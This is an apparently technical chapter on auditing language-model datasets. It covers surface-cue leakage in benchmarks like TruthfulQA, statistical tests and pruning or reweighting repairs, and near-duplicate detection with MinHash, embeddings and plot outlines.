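Another response to a low score is to use a stronger classifier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They trained it on a random half of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on the other half. It got 83% right, compared with 68.9% for the classifier that uses six surface features.

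The answers must therefore contain more usable information than the six features capture. But some of that information may be what the benchmark should test. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. You don't need the question to choose between these, and neither does a language model trained on enough text about digestion. A classifier that uses only the six features can't make this choice, because they ignore content. The 83% reflects both form and knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

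A bar exam would be a purer case of knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined 11,990 four-option questions from a similar exam, which Ukraine uses to test candidates for appellate judgeships. Surface features barely help. Always picking the option with the most words gets 30.1% right, against 25% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got 38.3%. One question asks what a child under 14 may do alone, and the options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". A reader who knows the civil code will recognise the first as the code's wording.

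Ovcharov then tried to filter out the questions that a model could answer this way. He showed Haiku only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped each question that it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right without seeing the questions, so filtering against one model offers little protection against one that knows more.

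A model can score above chance in such a test without using the text of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% of the filtered questions right because it answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" is the right answer to 29% of them. The position of the right answer therefore belongs on the auditor's feature list.

A strong options-only classifier is still useful for comparing datasets. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark where guessing among four options would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten would give 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions, but it is consistent with model-written wrong answers being easier to recognise.

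### Is every predictive word a fault?

High scores are also ambiguous, because the cue the classifier picks up may be part of the task, like the negations in TruthfulQA's answers about misconceptions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view of such cues in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should give any information about the label. With two labels, P(label | word) should be 1/2 for every word. In real film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, but it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader reads the rest. If the word alone predicts the label, a model can score well without being able to read the rest. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is a useful clue for someone who only wants to sort reviews.

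They also model how a writer's habits create such links. Suppose that a word has no connection with the label in a writer's first ideas, but the writer discards a share r of the ideas in which the word goes with label 0. Half of the ideas containing the word have label 1, and all of these survive. The other half shrinks by the share r, so

P(label 1 | word) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

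If a writer discards 46% of such ideas, about 65% of the examples containing the word will have label 1. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more data from the same writer or generator makes the link easier to detect but doesn't weaken it.

### Testing one word

To detect a link, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a word's occurrences that have a given label with the share p₀ expected without a link:

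z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of occurrences. Suppose a word occurs in 200 texts of a balanced dataset with two labels, and 130 of them are labeled "report it". Then p̂ is 0.65, p₀ is 0.5, and z = 0.15/0.0354 = 4.24. If there were no link between the word and the label, a z-value this high would come up about once in 90,000 tries.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the auditor is testing every word in the dataset. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 words and the usual 5% level, each word needs a p-value below 0.000005, or a z-value above 4.42. The word narrowly fails, but it would have passed with 132 texts instead of 130, or with the same 65% share in 400 texts, where z is 6.0.

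The test is very sensitive in large datasets. For a word with 20,000 occurrences, a share of 52% gives a z-value of 5.7. Such a link is real, but it improves on guessing by only two percentage points, so the auditor should report the share along with z.

The formula also holds only if the texts are independent. If the 200 texts came from 20 scenario families of ten, with all ten sharing one label and one plot, the evidence would amount to 13 families out of 20, and z would be 1.34.

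When Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words of SNLI, many more failed the test than earlier analyses had identified. The words with the highest z-values for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the crowd workers' habit of turning a caption into a neutral sentence by adding a purpose.

### Objections to balancing every word

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words achieves too little and that balancing everything destroys the data. In their example, two training texts are positive ("very good" and "not bad") and two are negative ("very bad" and "not good"). Each word occurs once with each label, so all four pass the test. But a model can memorise the word pairs instead of learning what "not" does, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

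Balancing word pairs as well would mean adding "very good" with a negative label, which makes no sense. Balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a usable compromise exists, and doubt that it would be desirable. For example, a model that has learned that people are usually happy to receive a gift can rely on this when a text doesn't say how someone felt.

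Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the test treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that in a set of reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive ratings. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the rating the same, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" exists only because these reviewers like pizza, and it could disappear or reverse among other reviewers.

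A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If reviewers wrote "wasn't bad" as often as "was good", and "wasn't good" as often as "was bad", neither the negation nor the adjective would predict the rating by itself, but changing either would reverse the rating. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify a spurious correlation, and that someone has to know the task.

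Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two questions: how likely is the label to change if the feature changes, and how likely is the label to appear if someone adds the feature to a text that lacks it? A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant. Negation scores high on the first and low on the second, so it is necessary but not sufficient.

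These questions work for the workplace scenarios. If the site manager signs off an untested sprinkler valve with no deadline, the right answer is still "report it", so the deadline is irrelevant and its link to the answer is a fault. If the valve had passed its test, the answer would change, so "untested" is part of the task. In TruthfulQA, deleting the negations from "No, there is probably no lasting harm" makes the answer false, so negation is also part of the task.

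How much a necessary feature should be allowed to reveal depends on what the dataset is for. For test sets, Gardner and colleagues have the better argument, since even a legitimate cue lets a model score well without the skill being tested. For training data, the objections are stronger, because a model has to learn what "not" does, and for that it needs varied examples of "not" with both labels more than it needs exact balance. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing affects the two kinds of feature differently. They took language inference data in which a feature had no link to the label, trained a model only on texts with the feature or only on texts without it, and tested it on the other group. Accuracy was about the same in both groups when the feature was irrelevant (two exclamation marks at the end), but much worse on the unseen group when the feature was necessary (the overlap in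 words between the two sentences).

### Removing the worst pairs

Once the auditor has decided that a link is a fault, the simplest repair is to delete examples. Namjoo and colleagues' procedure for this, Audit-Prune, is designed to keep as many question pairs as possible while bringing the audit's AUC down to a chosen limit θ. Because 790 pairs have too many subsets to try them all, it removes one pair at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the leak.

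For each pair i and feature f, let d(i, f) be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, and let D(f) be the average of these differences over the dataset. If β(f) is the classifier's weight on the feature, the pair's score is

b(i) = sum of |β(f)| × |d(i, f)| over the features for which d(i, f) and D(f) have the same sign

In an invented example, a classifier has a weight of 0.7 on the number of negations and 0.1 on the number of words, and true answers in the dataset generally have more of both. In one pair, the true answer is 2.5 standard deviations higher in negations and 1.2 in words, so the pair's score is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.87. In another, the true answer has fewer negations than the false one and is 0.5 standard deviations longer. The negations add nothing because they run against the trend, so the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Audit-Prune removes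 the first pair and keeps the second, which is useful because it contradicts the pattern.

After each removal, the program recalculates the standard deviations, the weights, the average differences and the cross-validated AUC. When the AUC reaches the limit, the program goes back through the removed pairs and restores any it can without pushing the AUC over the limit. It repeats this until it can restore no more. With a limit of θ = 0.53, it restored 89 pairs and ended with 476 of the 790, which the researchers released as TruthfulQA-476.

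Audit-Prune reached an AUC of 0.51 with 401 pairs left, while a simpler version without the recalculation, which scored all the pairs once and removed them in that order, never got the AUC below 0.583.

A classifier using the six features has an AUC of 0.528 on TruthfulQA-476, with a 95% interval of 0.503 to 0.557 and a p-value of 0.048. The procedure kept removing pairs until the AUC was low enough, so the AUC isn't an independent check of the repair.

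Namjoo and colleagues also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older filter that needs no list of features. Their version of AFLite converts each answer into an embedding and trains 64 simple classifiers on random halves of the data. It then removes the ten pairs whose labels the classifiers predict best, and repeats. With 476 pairs left, the six features still had an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 for random subsets of the same size.

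Audit-Prune was bound to do well in this comparison, which used the same six features it had optimised, and the researchers say the result isn't surprising. A third set of features, used by neither method, would have made a fairer test. AFLite uses embeddings, which carry meaning, so on this benchmark it may wrongly remove a pair because the false answer is obviously false.

Deleting pairs also changes what a benchmark covers. The pruned version of TruthfulQA keeps only 1 of 10 politics questions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, compared with 14 of 16 on misquotations and 12 of 13 on advertising. The losses probably fall where "no" is the natural answer. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and all 37 categories keep at least one pair. Fourteen open models still rank in much the same order on the smaller set, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between it and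 the full benchmark. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set.

### Rewriting and reweighting

Rewriting keeps every example but changes its wording. Gardner and colleagues analysed human edits to two datasets. They calculated that, under strong assumptions, small edits remove the links between single words and labels if the label changes about half the time for each word that the edits touch. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the label changed around 40% of the time for a typical word, and almost all the links became too weak to detect. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the rating, and the edited reviews had links about as strong as those in the originals. An editor who always reverses the rating will replace "amazing" with "awful", and both words still predict the rating.

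Every rewritten text also needs its label checked again, and rewriting can overcorrect. When Ovcharov had the wrong options in the judges' exam rewritten, accuracy without the questions fell to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy below chance is also a sign of a leak, because a model can raise its score by avoiding the option that looks right.

Reweighting makes some texts count more in training without changing the texts themselves. The filter described earlier kept 60 "report it" texts with a deadline and 30 without, and 30 "let it go" texts with a deadline and 60 without. Counting each text in the two smaller groups twice removes the link. Little information is lost, as the 180 weighted texts hold about as much as 160 equally weighted ones. (The usual formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.) If the groups had 90 and 2 texts,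 the rare ones would need a weight of 45, and the 184 texts would hold only about as much information as 16 equally weighted ones. In the original twelve scenarios, the rare groups are empty, so no weights can help. The developer can instead have the generator write the missing kinds of text, which is often the better repair, as long as the new texts go through the same audit.

### Reversing the cues

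Namjoo and colleagues tested whether cleaning a dataset improves what a model learns from it, using two new sets of 131 questions, each with a true and a false answer. A language model wrote the texts, a second one checked which answers were true, and the researchers then verified them against sources.

In the inverted set, the surface cues point to the false answer. The true answers are plain statements of 7 to 10 words without negations or hedges. The false ones open with a negation, contain a hedge and have 13 to 18 words, but still assert the misconception. One example in the generator's prompt begins, "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision". In early drafts, the negation often denied the misconception, which made the "false" answer true. The natural set has ordinary factual questions, written by a generator prompted to ignore negation, hedging and length.

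The researchers used nine language and embedding models to turn answers into vectors, without changing the models. For each model, they trained two logistic regressions to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, one on all 790 pairs and one on the cleaned set of 476. The table gives the share of new pairs in which the classifier scored the true answer higher, so guessing would get 0.5.

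| Model | Inverted, full | Inverted, cleaned | Natural, full | Natural, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| BGE-large | 0.344 | 0.458 | 0.649 | 0.603 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.534 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
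| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |

On the inverted set, the first five improved significantly after cleaning. Several had done worse than guessing when trained on the full data, so they had evidently learned to treat negation or length as a sign of truth. The smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement, because the nine averaged only 43% accuracy when trained on random subsets of 476 pairs, compared with 49% for the full data and 59% for the cleaned data.

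None of the nine changed significantly on the natural set, but seven got slightly worse, and 131 questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points. The averages were 63% with the full data, 61% with random subsets and 61% with the cleaned data, so most of the small loss probably comes from having fewer examples.

The experiment is good evidence that the leak in TruthfulQA can mislead a classifier trained on that dataset, and that cleaning the data reduces the effect. But the inverted set reverses the features that Audit-Prune targets, far more sharply than ordinary text would. The benefit for a model answering ordinary questions is therefore still unproven.

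### What remains after the repair

Namjoo and colleagues also ran the six-feature classifier on the new sets. On the inverted set it got every pair wrong, even when trained on the cleaned data. The remaining link in TruthfulQA-476 is weak, but it was evidently enough to point the classifier in the old direction. On the natural set, the classifier trained on cleaned data got 67.9% right, so the generator's answers differed in surface form even though the prompt had told it not to shape them that way.

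Pruning also leaves in place any leak that the feature list doesn't measure. In TruthfulQA, for example, only true answers contain the word "nothing". Audit-Prune balances the total number of negations, not the count of each word. Deleting pairs can't put "nothing" into a false answer, so in any surviving pair that contains the word, it still appears only in the true answer.

The same thing can happen with a filter based on a model. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The filtering lowered models' accuracy when they were prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it got 93% right on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

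An auditor can check for remaining leaks by holding out a second group of features, such as word counts and formatting, and using them only after the repair. If these features still predict the labels about as well as before, the pruning removed the cues on the first list but left other leaks in place.

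## How are near-duplicates across scenarios found?

A surface-feature classifier detects features that correlate with the label, so it won't detect that a generator has repeated the same few stories, which happens easily. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions in each of 200 separate requests. Of the questions from the last 50 requests, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was only 4%, so the problem depends heavily on the subject.

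The search methods differ in how much rewording they can see through. Three invented scenarios will serve to compare them:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dana sees a lab technician copy last month's calibration readings to meet a shipping deadline. Should she tell the manager? |
| New name | Omar sees a lab technician copy last month's calibration readings to meet a shipping deadline. Should he tell the manager? |
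| New setting | On a fishing boat, Jonas learns that the engineer has reused old pressure figures so they can sail tonight. Does he inform the captain? |

The new name changes two words out of twenty. The boat version shares the original's plot (a colleague passes off old measurements as new to save time) but almost none of its words.

### Exact matching

The simplest method finds identical texts. A program normalises each text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, and looks for hashes that occur more than once. This takes a single pass through the data.

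Normalisation matters because copies of a text often differ in trivial ways. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows two copies of a news sentence that differ by one comma. It also reports that 13.6% of the training examples in RealNews, a dataset of news articles, were near-duplicates, although the dataset's makers had already removed articles with the same first 100 characters.

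Exact matching also works on passages. Lee and colleagues searched for any run of 50 tokens that occurred in more than one text, and found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. In a synthetic dataset, this search would expose a stock paragraph that the generator repeats across otherwise different scenarios. It can't find duplicates among texts shorter than 50 tokens, which made up 90% of another dataset they examined.

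Exact matching misses a copy of a scenario in which only the names and pronouns differ. Replacing each of these with a placeholder first would make the two texts identical, but they still wouldn't match if the generator had also changed "shipping deadline" to "delivery deadline".

### Word overlap

Methods based on word overlap tolerate a few changes. They cut each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a fixed length. With three-word shingles, the original scenario becomes "Dana sees a", "sees a lab", "a lab technician" and so on, 18 in all. The Jaccard similarity of two texts A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

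J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing "Dana" to "Omar" alters one shingle, and changing "she" to "he" alters three. The two texts therefore share 14 of 22 shingles, a similarity of 0.64. Longer shingles make the measure stricter because each changed word affects more of them.

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that list divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The original and the version with the new name share 18 words in the same order, so their score is 36/40, or 0.9. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early method for having a language model write its own training tasks, added a new task to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing task was below 0.7.

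| Similarity to the original | New name | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, single words | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Jaccard, three-word shingles | 0.64 | 0 |
| Jaccard, five-word shingles | 0.52 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The Self-Instruct rule would reject the version with the new name and accept the boat scenario, which shares only the words "a" and "the" with the original.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

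For a few thousand scenarios, a program can compare every pair. A set of 5,600 has 15.7 million pairs, which take about 16 seconds at a million comparisons per second. A million documents have 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly six days at the same speed. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. *SEDD* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for deduplicating language-model data, and *PUFFER* (2026), a system for datasets that keep growing, still relies on it.

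MinHash replaces each text's shingles with a short list of numbers. Suppose every possible shingle gets a random number, and a text's MinHash value is the smallest number among its shingles. The original and the version with the new name have 22 different shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts get the same value exactly when the shingle with the smallest number is one of the 14 they share, so the chance of a match is 14/22, which is their Jaccard similarity.

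One comparison gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the process with, say, 100 random numberings, which in practice come from 100 hash functions. The resulting 100 values form the text's signature. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the texts' Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Leskovec (2025) calculates in *Mining Massive Datasets* that the signatures of 100,000 documents take up only 40 megabytes.

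Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing to select which pairs to compare. It divides each signature into b bands of r values. For each band, it puts texts with exactly the same r values into the same bucket. Two texts that share a bucket in at least one band become a candidate pair, and the program compares only those pairs.

The probability that a pair with Jaccard similarity s becomes a candidate follows in four steps:

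1. All r values in one band agree with probability s^r.
2. At least one value in that band differs with probability 1 − s^r.
3. This happens in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band therefore agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Leskovec divides each signature of 100 values into 20 bands of five. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, a given band agrees with probability 0.8^5 = 0.328, and none of the 20 agrees with probability (1 − 0.328)^20 = 0.00035, so the search misses about one such pair in 3,000. At a similarity of 0.3, a given band agrees with probability 0.00243, and about 5% of pairs agree in at least one band and become candidates. Checking them takes some time but does no other harm, since the program rejects them when it compares the full signatures.

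The values of b and r determine where the curve rises. The table compares Leskovec's setting with two from real pipelines. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which builds multilingual training data, uses 14 bands of eight, and Lee and colleagues use 450 bands of 20.

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
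| 0.6 | 0.802 | 0.211 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.565 | 0.302 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.924 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

More values per band make a chance match rarer, and more bands give a true duplicate more opportunities to match. Lee and colleagues can use many bands with many values in each because their signatures have 9,000 values.

Settings that suit web pages can fail on short scenarios. Lee and colleagues used five-word shingles, which give the original and the version with the new name a similarity of only 0.52. With 450 bands of 20, such a pair would have about one chance in 900 of becoming a candidate. Lee and colleagues then check the edit similarity of each candidate pair, which is one minus the ratio of the word changes needed to turn one text into the other to the length of the longer text. Here it is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, above their limit of 0.8, so this check would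 identify the pair as near-duplicates, but the pair would almost never reach it. An auditor with short texts should use shorter shingles and a more lenient setting, or compare all pairs.

The last step joins matching pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly. In C4, most clusters had two members, but 280 had more than 5,000 and the largest had 250,933. Much of this text was the same computer-generated page with different place names, businesses or dates, such as one advertisement for flights from Canada to Switzerland and another for flights from the USA to Croatia. A deduplication pipeline keeps one text per cluster. An auditor may prefer to keep them all and record each cluster as a scenario family, because grouped cross-validation requires these groupings.

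### Embeddings

To link the laboratory and the boat, a program needs some access to meaning. Embeddings provide it, because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have nearly identical embeddings.

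For each text, the auditor finds the most similar other text in the set and records their cosine similarity, called the nearest-neighbour similarity. The average over all pairs is much less informative. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.42 over the 12,720 pairs among its 160 generated scenarios, and takes this as a sign of low redundancy. But if a set consisted of 80 scenarios that each occurred twice, the 80 identical pairs would be only 0.6% of all pairs. They would raise an average of 0.42 to less than 0.43, even though every nearest-neighbour similarity would be 1.

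In a large set, a program can search approximately, commonly by sorting the vectors into groups in advance and looking only in the groups closest to a given text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, used FAISS, a software library for such searches, to find nearest neighbours in sets of up to 100 million web documents. An approximate search can miss the true nearest neighbour, so the similarities it reports may be too low but never too high. With a few thousand scenarios, approximation is unnecessary because the auditor can calculate every cosine.

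Clustering then shows how often each story occurs. As with MinHash, one method is to join all pairs above a similarity cut-off, but with embeddings a chain of moderately similar texts can easily merge unrelated stories. Density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN are less prone to this. If 200 of a dataset's 1,000 scenarios fall into one cluster, the dataset needs a closer look even if no two texts are nearly identical.

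There is good evidence that embeddings find repetition that word overlap misses. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for reworded versions of test problems from two programming benchmarks. They found candidates by cosine similarity and had a language model judge them. A MinHash filter with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences, would have removed at most 0.09% of the confirmed duplicates. All the standard methods they tried would together have removed 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other. These figures somewhat understate how well word overlap works, because Olmo's developers had already used it to filter the data, which removed the easy cases.

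Matching stories is harder than matching programming problems, as the contest described in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) shows. Systems had to decide which of two plot summaries was closer to a third in its course of events, outcome and theme, regardless of names and places. In an example from the instructions, a woman loses her purse and a stranger returns it. The right match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns a man's ring, not one in which a man finds his own lost backpack. Guessing would get 50% right. Word overlap (Jaccard similarity) got 56%, and two general-purpose embedding models got 58.5% and 66.75%.

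Hatzel and colleagues made the contest hard on purpose by keeping only items on which two language models disagreed. They report that human annotators often disagreed too, and estimate that a single annotator is right about 78% of the time. Embeddings will do better on the obvious repetitions in a typical synthetic dataset, but the results suggest that an embedding of a whole story reflects its setting and subject as well as its plot.

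One possible remedy is to replace names with placeholders before computing the embeddings. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, tried this with four models. One improved from 66.5% to 69.25%, and the other three got worse by between 0.75 and 3.25 points. The test had only 400 items, so the largest change was 13 items, which is too few to settle whether placeholders help. Replacing names also leaves the laboratory and the boat in the text.

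### Comparing outlines

A more thorough remedy is to strip each scenario down to its plot and compare the plots. A language model reads the scenario and fills in a fixed form, with roles in place of names and without details of the setting. The laboratory and the boat could both produce this outline:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | An employee, a dishonest colleague and their superior |
| Conflict | The colleague passes off old measurements as new to save time |
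| Options | Tell the superior or keep quiet |
| Outcome | Left open |

The program can then embed the outlines instead of the texts, compare them field by field, or give pairs of them to a judge model. Comparing by field lets the auditor decide how much each field counts. In a dataset about reporting problems at work, nearly every scenario offers the same two options, so matching options are weak evidence of duplication, and the auditor should give most of the weight to the conflict.

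The level of detail in the form's entries needs some care. If the form allows an entry as vague as "a colleague breaks a rule", the copied readings will match the untested sprinkler valve and probably every other case of wrongdoing in the set, but if it allows "copies calibration readings", they will again fail to match the boat scenario. The best way to find a level that works is to try the prompt on a few dozen pairs that people have already sorted.

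In the contest, the best embedding-based entry embedded only a description of the course of action, extracted by a language model, and got 72% right. The runner-up used the same embedding model, adjusted the vectors mathematically and got 71.25%. The difference is three items out of 400, so the result doesn't show that the extraction was what helped. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien combined embeddings of the full text with others for theme, plot and outcome. On 200 development items, their best mixture got 72.5% and the full text alone got 65%, but they had chosen the mixture on those same items. With one embedding model, changing the model that extracted the outlines moved the final score from 63% to 69%.

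Reading both stories together works better than comparing their vectors. The best entry that did this was built on language models and got 78% right. A judge model can therefore make the final decision if the number of pairs is manageable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used such a judge on sets of 30 generated scenarios about people seeking emotional support. The judge rejected any scenario that repeated an earlier one in structure or content. The generator was also instructed not to give any two scenarios in a set both the same occupation and the same cultural context. Scenarios can follow that rule and still share a plot, so it is particularly useful to check their structure as well.

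Thirty scenarios make 435 pairs, few enough for a judge to read them all. For 5,600 scenarios, the practical approach is to pick candidate pairs with embeddings of the texts and outlines, and show the judge only those.

### Setting the threshold

Every similarity score needs a threshold above which two texts count as near-duplicates. Many pipelines use a round number such as 0.8 or 0.85. But the same score reflects different degrees of similarity for different embedding models and kinds of text, so the auditor should calibrate the threshold on the dataset being audited.

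The auditor first writes down what counts as a duplicate, for example "same conflict and same outcome, whatever the names and setting". The auditor then sorts all pairs into bands by similarity, draws a random sample from each band, and has people label the pairs without seeing the scores. Sampling from all pairs at once would waste effort because nearly all the sampled pairs would be unrelated.

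Take an invented set of 2,000 scenarios, with 50 labelled pairs from each of the top four bands:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in the band | Duplicates among 50 labelled | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 4,000 | 1 | 80 |

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of all duplicates that the threshold flags. The four bands contain an estimated 550 duplicates. A threshold of 0.85 flags 400 pairs, of which 270 are duplicates, so its precision is 270/400, or 68%, and its recall is 270/550, or 49%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 flags 1,400 pairs, of which 470 are duplicates, so precision falls to 34% and recall rises to 85%.

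The calculation has to use the sizes of the bands. In the raw labels, 75 of the 86 duplicates lie above 0.85, which would suggest a recall of 87% instead of 49%.

Recall is also much less certain than precision. The estimate for the lowest band comes from one duplicate among 50 pairs, and the true number in that band could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 400. Almost two million more pairs have a cosine below 0.75, and if only one in 10,000 of them were a duplicate, that would add another 199. The auditor should therefore label more pairs in the large bands and look at pairs with matching outlines but a low cosine.

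The best threshold depends on what happens to the flagged pairs. If a program deletes one text from each pair, every false alarm removes a good scenario, so precision matters most. If a judge model checks the pairs again, or if the auditor only wants to keep families together in cross-validation, a lower threshold is safer.

Spiesberger and colleagues provide a real example of such a curve, though for programming problems. They looked only at the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each test problem. Almost none of the least similar of these were duplicates, but even above a cosine of 0.8, only 60% to 85% were.

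They also tested their judge model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. When the test problem was only a special case of the training problem, it missed 30% of the pairs for one benchmark and 16.5% for the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At the 5.5% rate, the lowest band of the invented example would produce about 216 false alarms from its 3,920 non-duplicates, compared with 80 real duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck every pair the first one flagged.

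### The NexForge audit

*NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger published audits of generated scenarios. Its system writes tasks for training AI agents to do office work and to operate a computer through typed commands. It starts from scenarios that describe a working context, such as an organisation, a professional role or a software system, and produces them in four ways. In the self-instruct branch, a model writes new scenarios after seeing some of those already accepted. The knowledge-graph branch splits the overall requirement into increasingly narrow situations. The two keyword branches draw keywords from a pool; one prompts the model with them and the other uses them for web searches.

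The audit of 5,600 accepted scenarios found no exact duplicates. The highest nearest-neighbour cosine similarity was 0.837, below the threshold of 0.85.

| Branch | Scenarios | Average cosine of all pairs | Median nearest-neighbour similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-instruct | 1,868 | 0.278 | 0.678 |
| Knowledge graph | 1,868 | 0.314 | 0.655 |
| Keywords, model only | 932 | 0.295 | 0.625 |
| Keywords, web search | 932 | 0.310 | 0.622 |

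The self-instruct branch has the lowest average similarity between scenarios but the highest median nearest-neighbour similarity. Its scenarios cover the widest range overall, but each tends to have another that closely resembles it, which the average alone would not show. Nearest-neighbour similarity tends to rise as a set grows, so only branches of equal size can be compared fairly. Among those, self-instruct is a little more repetitive than the knowledge graph, and the two keyword branches are almost equally repetitive.

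The headline result is weak evidence of variety, because the dataset could hardly have failed the audit. During generation, a filter rejected any new scenario whose embedding was too similar to that of one already accepted, and the audit used the same embedding model. Zhao and colleagues don't state the filter's cut-off, but if it was 0.85 or lower, a working filter guarantees that no pair exceeds 0.85. The audit confirms that the filter worked. But if the embedding model places the laboratory and boat scenarios far apart, neither the filter nor the audit will catch the pair.

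Lingo and Chhajer had the same difficulty. Their method rejects any idea whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.85, and their measure of repetition counts pairs above 0.85, so the score was certain to be zero. They repeated the measurement with a second embedding model and report that the result held. This is a better test because the second model could have found near-duplicates among the accepted ideas, although both models may well miss plots that are reused in new settings. Comparing outlines, or having people read the 50 closest pairs, would be an even more independent check.

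Zhao and colleagues also embedded 4,000 of the finished task descriptions, this time with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The median nearest-neighbour similarity was 0.797 and the maximum was 0.910, so they conclude that the descriptions don't duplicate one another. By the threshold they used for scenarios, at least one pair would count as a near-duplicate. That threshold may not suit these longer texts, where even random pairs for the same kind of work average a cosine similarity of 0.571. Without labelled pairs, we can't tell from a similarity of 0.910 alone whether two descriptions are versions of one task or different tasks in similar words.

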